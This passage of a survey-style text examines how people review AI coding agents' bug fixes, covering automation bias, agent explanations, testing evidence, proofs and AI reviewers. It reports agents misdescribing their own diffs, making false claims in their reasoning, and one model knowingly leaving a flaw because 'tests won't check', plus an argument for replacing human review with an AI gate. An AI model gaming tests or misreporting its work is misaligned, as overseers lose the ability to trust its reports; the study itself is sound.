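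This is more encouraging than Eladawy's result, perhaps because the tasks differed. Papotti's students only had to judge a patch, so they could reject it without writing a better one. Eladawy's students needed a fix and already had one that passed the tests. The wrong patches may also have differed, since Eladawy and colleagues deliberately chose ones that passed every test.

In the second half of the experiment, Papotti and colleagues told the students that some of the patches came from tools designed for security, and let them change their decisions. For one group this information was false. Students switched to the supposed security tools' patches significantly more often, whether or not the patches were correct. The data were inconclusive on whether a true claim had a different effect from a false one. The students had already seen the patches, and the new information did not show whether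 a particular patch was correct, although a specialist tool may deserve more trust on average.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it warrants. To demonstrate it, a study must show that people check less, that they do so because the output came from a machine, and that the checking they skipped was worth doing. Some researchers use the term differently. Alarcon and colleagues, for instance, use it to mean the expectation that machines never fail, which makes people lose trust sharply when one does.

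A false acceptance is not enough to show automation bias. A reviewer might accept fix A after an hour of careful work because nobody has told her how the lender treats new borrowers. Light checking is not always a bias either. If an agent's documentation fixes are almost never wrong and an error would do no harm, a quick look may be enough.

None of the experiments above meets all three requirements. Eladawy's 27 wrong fixes look like automation bias, but the students did not know whether a suggestion came from a person or a tool. A colleague's wrong patch might have misled them just as often, but no group received one for comparison. Tao and Cambronero did not compare human and machine sources either, and Yabesi varied only priority and seniority.

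Khojah's design nearly meets the first two requirements, because the code was the same and only the label changed. The result went in the other direction, with people looking longer at code they believed was AI-written. Participants in Alarcon's experiment also accepted fewer repairs from the machine, although they saw different code. Papotti's students did move towards patches because of what they heard about the source, but they were choosing between kinds of tool, and the researchers measured their decisions more than how they checked the patches.

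These results don't rule out automation bias in the workplace. Laboratory participants know they are being watched, and they use an unfamiliar tool for only about an hour. If people check less after a tool has been right for months, as Lena might, a session that short is unlikely to show it.

A decisive experiment would use one set of fixes, some correct and some wrong, that all pass the available tests. Researchers would label each fix at random as the work of an agent or a colleague and tell participants that both are right equally often, so they would have no good reason to check one less than the other. Ideally, working developers would review familiar code over several weeks. The researchers would record what each person checked, such as whether they ran the program or opened the code that calls the changed function. The researchers would also need to confirm that those checks could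 expose the faults.

They would then compare both error rates under each label. Automation bias would appear as less checking and a higher false acceptance rate for fixes with the agent label. They would also need the false rejection rate to tell whether people had become worse at distinguishing correct fixes from incorrect ones or simply more lenient.

Such a study would take a lot of developers' time. If the agent label raised the false acceptance rate from 25% to 40%, researchers would need about 150 judgments of wrong fixes under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, even if every judgment were independent. With one wrong fix in five, that means about 1,500 reviews, or five hours of work for each of 75 developers at 15 minutes per review. Including more wrong fixes would save time, but participants who kept finding faults would soon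 become more suspicious than they are at work.

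## Explanations in words and whether they are true

A reviewer with 15 minutes will probably start with the explanation that comes with a fix, because it is much shorter than the code. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Explainable automated debugging via large language model-driven scientific debugging* that practitioners surveyed by Noller and colleagues most often said an explanation that included the bug's root cause would be a helpful output from a repair tool.

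### Four explanations of one wrong fix

An explanation can address what caused the fault, what the change does, why the tool chose this change over others, or how the tool arrived at it. The table shows what an agent might write about fix A, which makes `late_share` return 0 for a borrower with no payments and so gives new borrowers the best rate.

| Subject | What the agent might write | Is it true? |
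|---|---|---|
| Cause of the fault | "`late_share` divides by the number of payments. A new borrower has none, so the program divides by zero and crashes." | Yes |
| Effect of the change | "The function now returns 0 for an empty list and works as before for any other list." | Yes, but it covers only this function |
| Reason for the choice | "A borrower with no payments has no late payments, so 0 is the natural value. No other code has to change." | No, because `choose_rate` now treats new borrowers as perfect ones |
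| Route to the fix | "I reproduced the crash with the failing test, added the check and reran the test suite. All tests pass." | Yes, but the agent never opened `choose_rate` |

All four explanations read well, but only three are true. The explanation of the cause would fit fix B equally well, so it can't help a reviewer tell the two fixes apart. Only the reason for the choice contains a claim the reviewer could disprove, by looking for code that uses the result.

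An explanation is faithful if it is true of the fix, or of how the tool produced it, and not merely convincing. A reviewer can check a claim about the fix against the code, and a claim about which commands the agent ran against the log. A claim about why a language model produced 0 is much harder to check, because it concerns a computation that nobody can read directly. A fix can also be wrong even when its explanation is faithful, since an agent could truthfully report that it made the code return 0 because that was the shortest change that passed the test.

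### AutoSD: explaining a fix by testing hypotheses

Older repair tools found fixes in ways that gave a developer little to learn from. A search tool that has tried thousands of edits can report only that this one passed. Kang and colleagues built AutoSD to work more like a person with a debugger, a program that pauses other programs and displays the values inside them. On the lender's crash, it would go through these steps:

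1. AutoSD gives a language model the faulty function, the failing test, the error message and instructions for debugging by experiment.
2. The model writes a hypothesis, such as "the list is empty when the program reaches the division". It also predicts what an experiment would show and writes the command for it, here to pause at that line and print `len(payments)`.
3. A real debugger runs the command and returns the value, which is 0. (An experiment can also be a trial edit followed by the failing test.)
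4. The model compares the value with its prediction and marks the hypothesis as supported, rejected or undecided. It then either tries another hypothesis, for up to three rounds, or declares the debugging finished.
5. AutoSD removes the rejected hypotheses and asks the model for a fix.

The explanation is the record of these steps. It is good evidence about the cause of the crash because the 0 came from running the program. But it supports fix A and fix B equally, since no experiment in the debugger could show what rate the lender wants to offer new borrowers.

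Kang and colleagues also tried letting the model make up the debugger's output. With the real debugger, fixes from runs that the model had declared finished were 12.4 percentage points more likely to pass the tests than fixes from other runs. With invented output, they were 11 points less likely to pass. Both versions can produce a fluent account of an experiment, but the model's declaration that it had finished was a sign of a better fix only when the experiment had actually been run.

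AutoSD fixed about as many bugs as the same model did when asked for a fix directly, but took nearly five times as long. It fixed more of the 200 artificial bugs (187 compared with 177) but slightly fewer real ones in total. The model was an early version of ChatGPT, so its repair rates are out of date.

Twenty people, 14 students and six professional developers, then reviewed patches from AutoSD. Each person judged four correct patches and two wrong ones, and saw explanations for three of the six, chosen at random. All the patches passed the test that had revealed the bug.

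- **Accuracy:** Across the 12 bugs in the study, people with the explanation judged the patch more accurately on seven and less accurately on two. They did better on five of the six bugs from real projects. The overall effect was statistically significant, but only ten people judged each patch, so one person's answer could change a result considerably.
- **Speed:** Explanations made no significant difference to the time people took on any bug.
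- **Preference:** 70% of participants said explanations were important in a repair tool, and 55% were satisfied with AutoSD's. Only one of the six professionals was satisfied.

The professionals found the explanations wordy and wanted them to refer to the program's specification or business rules. They said that without these references, they would have to verify an explanation rigorously and would still gain little from it. Fix A supports their view, because a full explanation of the division by zero leaves out the lender's policy.

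On one bug, the participants who misjudged the patch had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. On another, AutoSD tried to pause the program at a line that the test never reached, and the model's output then began to suggest that the test was at fault. The resulting patch passed the test but was wrong. Participants who saw this muddled explanation judged the patch more accurately than those who didn't. A polished summary of the same run might have hidden these problems.

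### Descriptions written by a language model

More often, a language model writes a description after the fix is made, and the reviewer reads it at the top of the pull request. In *Evaluating Explanations for Software Patches Generated by Large Language Models*, Sobania, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 explain patches that a search-based tool had made for 30 real bugs. On average, 84% of the explanations were correct and 54% were complete, but an explanation counted as correct or complete if at least one of three tries was. A reviewer normally sees only one try, so these figures overstate how often a reviewer would get a correct or complete explanation.

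GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the difference between a correct explanation and a complete one still matters. For example, the table's description of fix A's effect is correct but omits the new borrowers' rate.

Agents' descriptions can also be wrong about what is in the diff. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents in the AIDev dataset. A program scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. It flagged 406 (1.7%) as clearly inconsistent with the code. The rate was 2.1% for bug fixes, and across agents it ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

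These rates are rough. The researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand and found that about a quarter of the program's flags were mistaken and that it had missed 45% of the inconsistent descriptions. The program would also miss the error in fix A's explanation, because "No other code has to change" is a reasonable length for a two-line fix and doesn't mention any file that the agent left untouched.

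Gong and colleagues classified 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly inconsistent with the code changes. In 45% of them, the agent described changes it had not made. Another 22% left out significant changes, and 19% were unfinished or generic text. A reviewer can discover that a described change is missing by looking for it in the diff. An unmentioned change is more dangerous, especially in a long diff, because she has no reason to look for it.

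Maintainers accepted 28% of the pull requests flagged for poor descriptions and 80% of the others. This gap is weak evidence that maintainers notice bad descriptions, because more than half of the flagged pull requests came from Copilot, and maintainers accepted only 3% of those. Many of Copilot's may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and for notes such as "I'm starting to work on it". For the other four agents combined, the acceptance rates calculated from the paper's figures are about 62% for flagged pull requests and 82% for the rest. So maintainers usually accepted these agents' changes despite the poor descriptions, though some may have read the code and found it sound.

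Agents do better on other measures. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions had an average similarity of 0.94 to their diffs, compared with 0.93 for people's, according to one of the models it used to compare the meaning of text and code. But a high similarity score doesn't show that a description is true. A description stating that `late_share` returns `None` would probably score about as well for fix A as one stating that it returns 0. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing individual commits, but people were better at summarising a whole pull request, which is what a reviewer needs more when deciding whether to merge.

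### Influence scores

Feature attribution explains a model's output without relying on the model's own explanation. It gives each part of the input a score for how much that part influenced the output. SHAP, a widely used method, compares the outputs with and without a given part across many combinations of the other parts, and averages the differences. For fix A, the highest scores might go to the division, to `len(payments)` and to the name of the test.

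*Scholia* (Lamahewage, Cooray and colleagues, 2025) turns SHAP scores into a written explanation and a picture of how the influential pieces of code shaped the patch. In a survey of 106 people, 69% agreed that the written version was easy to understand, compared with 64% for the picture and 18% for plain SHAP. These results don't show whether the explanations help people judge patches more accurately.

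Influence scores are evidence of how a tool arrived at a fix, and they might reveal what the model didn't see. If `choose_rate` had no score because the model never received it, a reviewer would know to read it herself. But she couldn't tell from the scores whether 0 is the right value. The method also suits a model with a short input better than an agent. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites a study showing that an agent's average run can involve from 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Scoring that much text would take a lot of computation, and the scores would be hard to take in.

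### Trajectories and tools for reading them

An agent's trajectory is the fullest account of how it produced a fix, but few reviewers have time to read one. Ceka and colleagues had a language model briefly summarize each step, as in "Present bug report about InheritDocstrings", so that people could follow the trajectories and check them by hand.

Hutter and Pradel's tool AgentStepper presents a trajectory as two chats side by side, one between the agent's controlling program and its language model, and the other between that program and its tools. A language model summarises each message in a sentence, and users can open the full text. AgentStepper also saves the code after every tool call, so users can see each intermediate change as a diff. They can pause a running agent, edit a prompt or a tool's output, and let the agent continue.

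Hutter and Pradel tested AgentStepper with 12 computer science students, half of them doctoral candidates. Six used AgentStepper and six used the raw logs. The two groups scored about the same on 14 questions about a run in which an agent had got stuck repeating an edit, with a median of 67% for the AgentStepper group and 64% for the other.

The participants then looked for bugs in the controlling programs of two other agents. People with AgentStepper found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for people with logs. Across all the tasks, people with AgentStepper rated their frustration at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for people with logs. Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant difference for each bug. However, for each bug, three of five people succeeded with AgentStepper and one of six with logs, and Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives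 p = 0.24. The participants were also debugging agents rather than judging fixes, so the study can't show that reading a trajectory improves review.

One of the two bugs shows what a trajectory can add. The agent's editing tool reported success without changing the file. A description based on the agent's messages would have repeated the false report, but the saved diffs showed that the code was unchanged.

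Developers seem to value an agent's running commentary even though they don't always read it. The 36 software engineers in *Useful but Unwieldy* (2026) considered it indispensable for transparency and trust. But they also found some of it too long or too technical, or felt that the agent was talking to itself, and some of them read it selectively or gave up on it.

### False claims in an agent's reasoning

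Many current models write out long reasoning before they act, and a reader may take it for a true account of the fix. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, checked the factual claims in this reasoning. They ran four open-weight models, which expose their full reasoning, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks often need patches of hundreds of lines.

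A language model extracted every claim about the existing code, the task's requirements or what a fix would achieve, an average of 191 claims per run. A separate agent checked each claim against the original code and the documentation, and refuted 11.2% of them. The researchers agreed with 86% of the refutations they checked by hand, so they estimate that at least 9.6% of the claims were false.

Only 5.5% of the models' claims about what the task required were refuted, compared with 13.5% of claims about existing code and 14.7% of claims about what a fix would achieve. About one in nine of the confirmed false claims referred to something that didn't exist or to the wrong item. Usually the function or file was real but the model incorrectly described how it worked, which is harder for a reader to notice.

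In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a method to check a cache's settings and wrote that the program's loader would call it. The loader checks only the top-level settings, so the method never ran and the program kept accepting invalid values. A reviewer would have had to read the loader to discover this.

A reviewer can't judge a fix by counting false claims. About 97% of the successful runs contained at least one, but they succeeded because the agent later discovered its mistake or the patch didn't depend on the claim. The newer models solved more tasks than the older ones but also made more false claims, largely because they wrote much longer reasoning. Still, Wang and colleagues traced 127 of the 188 failed patches to particular false claims. Those claims were only about one in 26 of the false claims in the failed runs.

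To test the link, they replayed each of these runs to just before the agent submitted its patch, told it the correct fact and let it revise. The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 cases (89%). Most of the patches still failed, often because they had other defects.

These results are about whether the reasoning was true. They are weaker evidence that it was faithful in the stronger sense that the beliefs the model wrote down led it to the patch. An agent that learns of a mistake just before submission might correct it even if its written reasoning had not contributed to the mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect what a model computes.

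A more direct test would change one possible influence and keep everything else the same. Researchers could add a comment to the lender's bug report suggesting that the function return 0, then run an agent many times with and without the comment. If the comment made fix A much more common, but the agent still said that 0 was "the natural value" and never mentioned the comment, its explanation would be unfaithful.

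A reviewer often doesn't need this kind of faithfulness to decide whether to merge a fix. Whether `late_share` should return 0 depends on the lender's policy, and a reason that a model produced afterwards may still be a good one. Faithfulness matters more when the reasoning shows that the agent was aiming at something other than a correct fix. In one of Wang's runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left a flaw in its patch because, it wrote, "tests won't check", and the patch passed. Someone who had read that remark would have known exactly where to look, but users of commercial models typically can't see the full reasoning.

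A tool can also filter an agent's reasons before a person reads them. RETRACE, the system in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026), rebuilds the argument for a repair and requires each step to be based on the bug report, code in the repository or an earlier step. It then checks whether the patch implements the repair that the argument supports. This should remove reasons with no basis in the code, but it can't supply a policy that nobody has written down.

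### Whether explanations improve review

The argument that explanations improve review depends on four premises: the reviewer reads the explanation, the explanation is true, it covers the point that determines whether the fix is correct, and checking it takes her less effort than checking the code without it. If all four hold, she should accept fewer wrong fixes without rejecting more correct ones.

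None of these premises is reliable. Some of the engineers in *Useful but Unwieldy* stopped reading the commentary, and about a tenth of the checkable claims in Wang's study were false. Fix A shows that an explanation can be true and still fail to address the main issue. The remaining premise, about effort, matters most for what happens when a reviewer reads a plausible explanation. Experiments on this have had mixed results.

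The largest recent experiment on code found no overall benefit from explanatory comments. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. Half of the assertions were wrong. Some assertions had no comment, and others had an English comment that was exact, too strict, too loose, or too strict in some ways and too loose in others.

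Participants accepted 51% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26% of the correct ones. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. One function, for example, returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion for it failed whenever the first list contained a shared item twice, and only 10% of the people who saw the assertion noticed that it was wrong.

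Even exact comments did not measurably improve accuracy, although people spent longer on the task when they had a comment. Accuracy was lowest when comments were too loose because they left out a condition. For fix A, "handles borrowers with no payments" would be too loose. With loose comments, 54% of judgments were right, compared with 63% with no comment. That gap could be due to chance, but people did significantly worse with loose comments than with exact ones, and were significantly more confident than people with no comment.

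The experiment used assertions for very short functions, so it is indirect evidence about fixes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the comments, but the choice of models matters less because the researchers sorted the comments by quality themselves. A better model would produce more exact comments, but exact comments did not help either.

Explanations can also increase trust without improving judgment. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants trusted an AI review tool more when it gave fuller explanations, but followed its recommendations most often when the explanations were moderate. The experiment did not compare correct recommendations with flawed ones, so it could not show whether explanations helped participants catch mistakes. Research on other kinds of decisions gives some cause for concern. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding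 Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations could raise reliance on an AI whether or not it was right, and *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites a similar finding for incorrect explanations.

In AutoSD's study, by contrast, participants judged patches more accurately with explanations, including both wrong patches from real projects. One likely reason is that AutoSD's explanations included the value of a variable when the bug occurred, which reviewers would otherwise have had to run the program to find. The comments in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues restated, in English, an assertion that participants could already see. Neither study tested whether this difference affected accuracy, and AutoSD's study was small.

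*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises research outside programming on how people check an AI's answers. In five experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people engaged more with a task, instead of just accepting the AI's answer, when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. Fok and Weld reviewed the wider literature and concluded that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer.

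The advice from Sterz and colleagues to form a view before seeing the machine's answer also has some experimental support. In other experiments cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, people were less likely to rely too much on an AI when they had to engage with the task first. Some students in AutoSD's study thought through the patch on their own without being told to, then compared their conclusions with the explanation.

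An explanation that made fix A easy to check might read: "The code now returns 0 for a borrower with no payments. `choose_rate` gives the best rate for any share below 0.05, so new borrowers will now get it. I found nothing that states whether the lender wants this." This is longer than any explanation in the table, but still only three sentences. A reviewer could confirm the second sentence by reading the four lines of `choose_rate`, and she would know what to ask the credit team.

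To write that explanation, the agent would have to trace where the result goes, and an agent that had done so might have written fix B instead. But a team can ask the agent to state with every fix which code uses the changed result, what will now happen there, and what it could not find out. Some of the answers will be wrong, but a reviewer can quickly check one that names a function and a value. Checking a claim like "no other code has to change" requires searching the whole program.

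## Evidence a reviewer can check by running the program

"New borrowers will now get the best rate" is an assertion, even if it is true. A reviewer can get evidence for it by running `choose_rate` on a borrower with no payments and checking the result. The result is evidence because she can reproduce it and because it would be different if the fix behaved differently. An agent's statement that all tests pass is also only an assertion until the reviewer, or a server the agent doesn't control, runs them.

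People and agents both assert things they could have measured. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people, all meant to improve performance. About four in five in each group reported some validation, but that includes arguments that the new code should be faster. Only about half of the validated pull requests in each group gave any performance figure. Agents used benchmarks less often than people (46.1% compared with 57.2%), although the gap had closed by the end of the study in June 2026.

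### Testing fixes A and B

The evidence for a bug fix can be, from weakest to strongest, a test that fails before the fix and passes after it, a comparison of old and new behavior on many inputs, a description of exactly which inputs the fix affects, a property checked on generated inputs, or a proof. The table applies the first four to the lender's crash. Fix A returns 0 for a borrower with no payments, and fix B returns `None` and handles it in `choose_rate`.

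| Evidence | Fix A | Fix B | Does it expose fix A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that `late_share([])` does not crash | Fails before, passes after | Fails before, passes after | No |
| Old and new `late_share` compared | Empty list: crash before, 0 now | Empty list: crash before, `None` now | Not by itself |
| Old and new `choose_rate` compared | New borrower: crash before, best rate now | New borrower: crash before, standard rate now | Yes, to someone who knows the lender's policy |
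| Description of affected inputs | Borrowers with no payments | Borrowers with no payments | No |
| Property: only borrowers with a history get the best rate | Fails | Passes | Yes |

The test has to fail on the old code, because otherwise it may never have reached the bug.

Differential testing runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and lists every difference in behavior. It is good at catching side effects. If fix C's rewrite of the monthly statements changed how the program rounds a total, the comparison could reveal that even if no one had written a test for rounding. But a difference is not necessarily a mistake, since every successful bug fix changes some behavior. If the old version crashed on an input and the new one gives the best rate, someone still has to decide whether the best rate is right.

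A reviewer also needs inputs that show what the fix changed. Kuchta, Palikareva and Cadar, in *Shadow Symbolic Execution for Testing Software Patches*, point out that tests written to cover a patch often trigger only behavior that is the same in both versions. For example, a test using a borrower with ten payments would run fix A's new check but return the same rate as before. To search for inputs that trigger the new behavior, their technique runs both versions together using symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and works out which values lead down each path through the code.

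### AvicennaPatch: describing the affected inputs

A long list of differences in behaviour is hard to read. *Which Inputs Trigger my Patch?* (Eberlein, Raselimo and Grunske, 2025) presents AvicennaPatch, a tool that summarises them. It runs the original and patched programs and finds inputs on which they behave differently. It then looks for a rule that describes those inputs in terms of their parts and the values of those parts. It generates new inputs to test the rule, and revises the rule if they contradict it.

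For the lender's crash, a tool like this might start with the tentative rule that the fix affects borrowers with no late payments. It would then try a borrower with a single on-time payment, who gets the best rate from both versions, and narrow the rule to borrowers with no payments at all. The reviewer would learn that the fix probably doesn't change anyone else's rate. She can test the rule herself on new inputs. AvicennaPatch builds on a tool called Avicenna, whose documentation on PyPI, the Python package index, shows how to generate such inputs from a diagnosis.

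The rule is the same for fixes A and B, so she can use it to identify which borrowers to ask about, but not to determine what rate they should get. Eberlein and colleagues tried AvicennaPatch on 12 patches to seven programs and judged its explanations effective and general. This evaluation doesn't show whether the explanations help reviewers make better decisions.

### iFix: comparing rival fixes

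If a repair tool offers several fixes that pass the tests, a reviewer can compare them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Why It's Correct*, built iFix to help reviewers do this. Their main example is a bug in a Java statistics library. The program multiplied two sample sizes of 1,500 and then multiplied by 3,001. The result was too large for the integer type, so it wrapped round to a negative value, and the program then tried to take its square root. A repair tool produced 33 patches that passed every test, including one that replaced a sample size with 4.

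iFix works through these steps:

1. It groups the patches by how similar their text is, into at most five groups. It shows one patch from each group, starting with the one closest to the faulty code.
2. It runs the failing test and records the chain of function calls that led to the faulty line.
3. It selects the variables to display. Starting with the value that the faulty line computes, it finds the variables computed from that value, then the variables computed from those, until there are no more. It does the same in the functions further up the chain, beginning with the arguments they passed down.
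4. It runs the test on the faulty program and on the patched versions, logging the values of those variables and of expressions that use them.
5. It lines the values up in a table for each function, with a column for the faulty code and one for each patch, and colours the differences. If a loop runs many times, the table shows the first round in which the values differ.
6. The user can open a group to see more patches like the one shown, or exclude the whole group. This feedback changes which patches are on the list, but iFix still ranks them by closeness to the faulty code.

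In the example, the table shows that the faulty program produced a negative number from only positive ones. A developer who recognises this as an overflow can pick the patch that changes only the number type.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested iFix with 20 students and eight professional developers. Each person worked on three of four real bugs, with up to 20 minutes per bug. They used iFix for one bug, a plain list of patches for another, and InPaFer for the third. InPaFer is an earlier tool that filters patches based on the user's answers to questions, such as what the faulty function should return.

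| | iFix | InPaFer | Plain list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a correct patch, of 28 | 28 | 26 | 20 |
| Average time in minutes | 7.5 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| Felt confident in the patch, of 28 | 21 | 10 | 7 |

The time savings over both alternatives were statistically significant. The difference between 28 and 26 correct choices could easily be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between 28 and 20. Only one person using iFix also opened the ordinary debugger, so the others seem to have found the values they needed in the tables.

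In a separate test on 31 bugs, the correct patch had an average rank of 1.7 in iFix's ordering and 3.5 in the repair tool's own. The calculation assumes that the user opens the right groups.

Every list in the user study contained a correct patch, so the study can't show whether people using iFix would reject a list with no correct patch. The patches also came from a tool released in 2021. A coding agent usually submits one fix, so a reviewer would have to ask for several attempts before she could compare them.

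iFix would not have helped much with the lender's crash. It handles only patches that change a single place in the code, which rules out fix B. Even without that restriction, its tables would cover only the functions that the failing test runs. The lender's test calls `late_share` directly, so the reviewer would see 0 for fix A and `None` for fix B, but nothing from `choose_rate`. Fix A would also rank first, because it is closer to the original code.

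### Properties checked on generated inputs

A property is a rule that should hold for every input of some kind. In property-based testing, a library generates many inputs, discards any that the rule doesn't cover, and checks the rule on the rest. The property in the table's last row might look like this in Python:

```python
@given(lists(any_payment))    # generates many lists of payments
def test_best_rate_needs_history(payments):
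    if choose_rate(Borrower(payments)) == BEST_RATE:
        assert len(payments) > 0
```

With fix A, this test fails as soon as the library generates an empty list. With fix B, it passes.

A sensible-looking property can also accept the wrong fix and reject the correct one, however many inputs the library tries. Suppose a developer writes that the late share multiplied by the number of payments must equal the number of late payments. For an empty list, Fix A, which is wrong, satisfies this rule because 0 times 0 is 0. Fix B, which is correct, makes the test crash because Python can't multiply `None` by a number.

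Agents can write properties too. *AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) describes a system that reads a bug report, generates several inputs that should trigger the bug, and generalises them into a property-based test. It runs the test on the faulty program and adjusts it until every generated input fails for the reported reason. The system rejects a patch if any generated input still fails on the patched program. It also writes conditions that hold inside the program only when the bug occurs, such as "`len(payments)` is 0 at the division".

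Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury ran these tests on an agent's patches for 396 bugs. The tests rejected 105 of the 245 wrong patches and 19 of the 151 correct ones, so the false acceptance rate was 57% and the false rejection rate was 13%. Tests written by OpenHands, a general coding agent using the same model (GPT-5-mini), rejected only 47 of the wrong patches and 15 of the correct ones. AutoCodeSherpa's tests were a better filter, but more than half of the patches they accepted were wrong.

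The researchers examined the 140 wrong patches that their tests had missed. In 53 cases, the test checked only that an error no longer occurred, and fix A would pass such a test. In another 51, the bug report described the faulty behavior but not fully what the program should do instead. The report of the lender's crash has the same gap.

### Proofs

A proof can cover every input. Someone writes a specification in a formal language, and a verifier program uses logic to check that the code satisfies it. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) produced specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, working from the developers' existing fixes. They also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on these tasks. About a quarter of its patches that passed the benchmark's hidden tests were still wrong on some input.

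When the researchers gave the model a correct formal specification, it resolved 95.1% of the tasks, up from 85.0%. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and the others usually failed because they covered only part of the required behavior. "`late_share` never crashes" is a specification of this kind, and a verifier would accept a proof that fix A satisfies it.

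The proofs also don't apply directly to the code that users run. The verifiers can't check ordinary Python projects, so Ma and colleagues proved facts about a separate version of the changed code. They assumed, rather than proved, how the existing functions that this code calls behave. They tested these assumptions on generated inputs and compared the separate version with the real code on at least 100,000 inputs. Such a proof therefore still depends partly on differential testing.

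A patch can fail its tests even when the program submitted with it has been proved correct. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training an agent to submit a proved program together with a patch to the real repository. By the end of the more successful of two training runs, 88.1% of attempts had a fully verified program, but only 72.5% had a patch that passed the hidden tests. At least 15% of attempts therefore included a valid proof and a patch that failed.

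### What reviewers receive

The fixing systems with published details mostly supply the weaker kinds of evidence. Meta's Engineering Agent reruns the failing test, and CodeMender replays the attack. The research agent in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) compiles the patched program with a detector for memory errors, replays the input that caused the crash and reruns the project's existing tests. It submits the first patch that passes all three checks, without looking for other inputs on which the old and new versions differ.

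Stronger comparisons appear mainly in benchmarks, where a correct fix already exists. Meta (2025) checks security patches in its AutoPatchBench benchmark with differential testing and with fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs. PatchDiff, the tool in *Are “Solved Issues” in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), tests for differences in behavior between an agent's patch and the developers' patch.

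Some checks also sound more formal than they are. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a language model can use "semi-formal" reasoning to judge if two patches are equivalent, but the model's judgment doesn't prove that they are.

In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to measure how often pull requests come with evidence that suits the change. They matched 1,454 pull requests by agents with the same number by people, from the same repositories, around the same time and, where possible, of similar size. Their tool looked for evidence at four levels, from the original requirement down to individual functions. Depending on the level, it found evidence missing from 42% to 65% of the agents' pull requests and from 48% to 74% of people's. The researchers had expected agents to leave out evidence more often than people.

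These percentages are unreliable. A language model judged three of the four levels, and a quarter of the tool's verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the run. Across the four levels, the tool matched human labels between 4% and 60% of the time, well short of the 80% minimum that Dautovi and Wu had set. The two human raters agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, so their labels were a poor standard for judging the tool.

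At the level of individual functions, the researchers used a fixed rule to check for a related test file, so the wording of the pull request could not affect the result. Agents' pull requests had such a file six percentage points more often than people's, whereas their lead at the other three levels was about 17 points. After the researchers adjusted for size and for whether the pull request linked to an issue, the six-point lead was no longer statistically clear. The model may therefore have been responding partly to how well agents present their work. By the simplest count, which is more dependable, 32.5% of agents' pull requests and 23.7% of people's included changes to tests, though a changed test file may have nothing to do with the bug.

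### One mistake in both the fix and the test

If the agent that wrote fix A also writes a test expecting 0, the test will fail on the old code and pass on the new, as a correct test would. A reviewer who runs it confirms only that the agent's fix and test are consistent with each other.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt meant to prevent this. Under the prompt, an agent that has submitted a fix must assume the fix is wrong and work out the expected results again from the bug report alone. According to the prompt, wrong patches most often survive review because someone took the expected answer from the current code's output. This is sound advice when the bug report includes the right result. The lender's report describes only the crash, so an agent that followed the prompt would still have to guess the rate.

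The expected result has to come from someone who knows what the program should do, and that person may not read code. An agent can help by turning a comparison of old and new behavior into a question: "A borrower with no payments used to crash the program and now gets the best rate. Is that right?" Someone on the credit team could answer without opening the diff.

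## Review by a second AI model

A team that is short of reviewers could have a second AI model review each generated fix. The model might decide by itself which fixes to merge, or it might list possible problems for a human reviewer. To decide by itself, it must rarely accept bad fixes or reject good ones, whereas a list of problems only has to help the reviewer do better than she would alone.

### The case for removing the human reviewer

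Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues for the gate. He draws on existing research and presents no new experiment. His argument has five premises:

1. Teams review code to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep everyone aware of changes.
2. Agents can serve all four goals at least as well as people, and do so faster and more cheaply.
3. People who review agents' code give no real assurance. Its errors are hard to see in a diff, so reviewers approve whatever looks right.
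4. Human review can't keep up with the amount of code that agents write.
5. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain for people to find, but human review costs as much as before. At large organisations it takes 10 to 15% of developers' working hours.

Monperrus concludes that an independent agent should approve most changes, including bug fixes. People would decide only on high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen.

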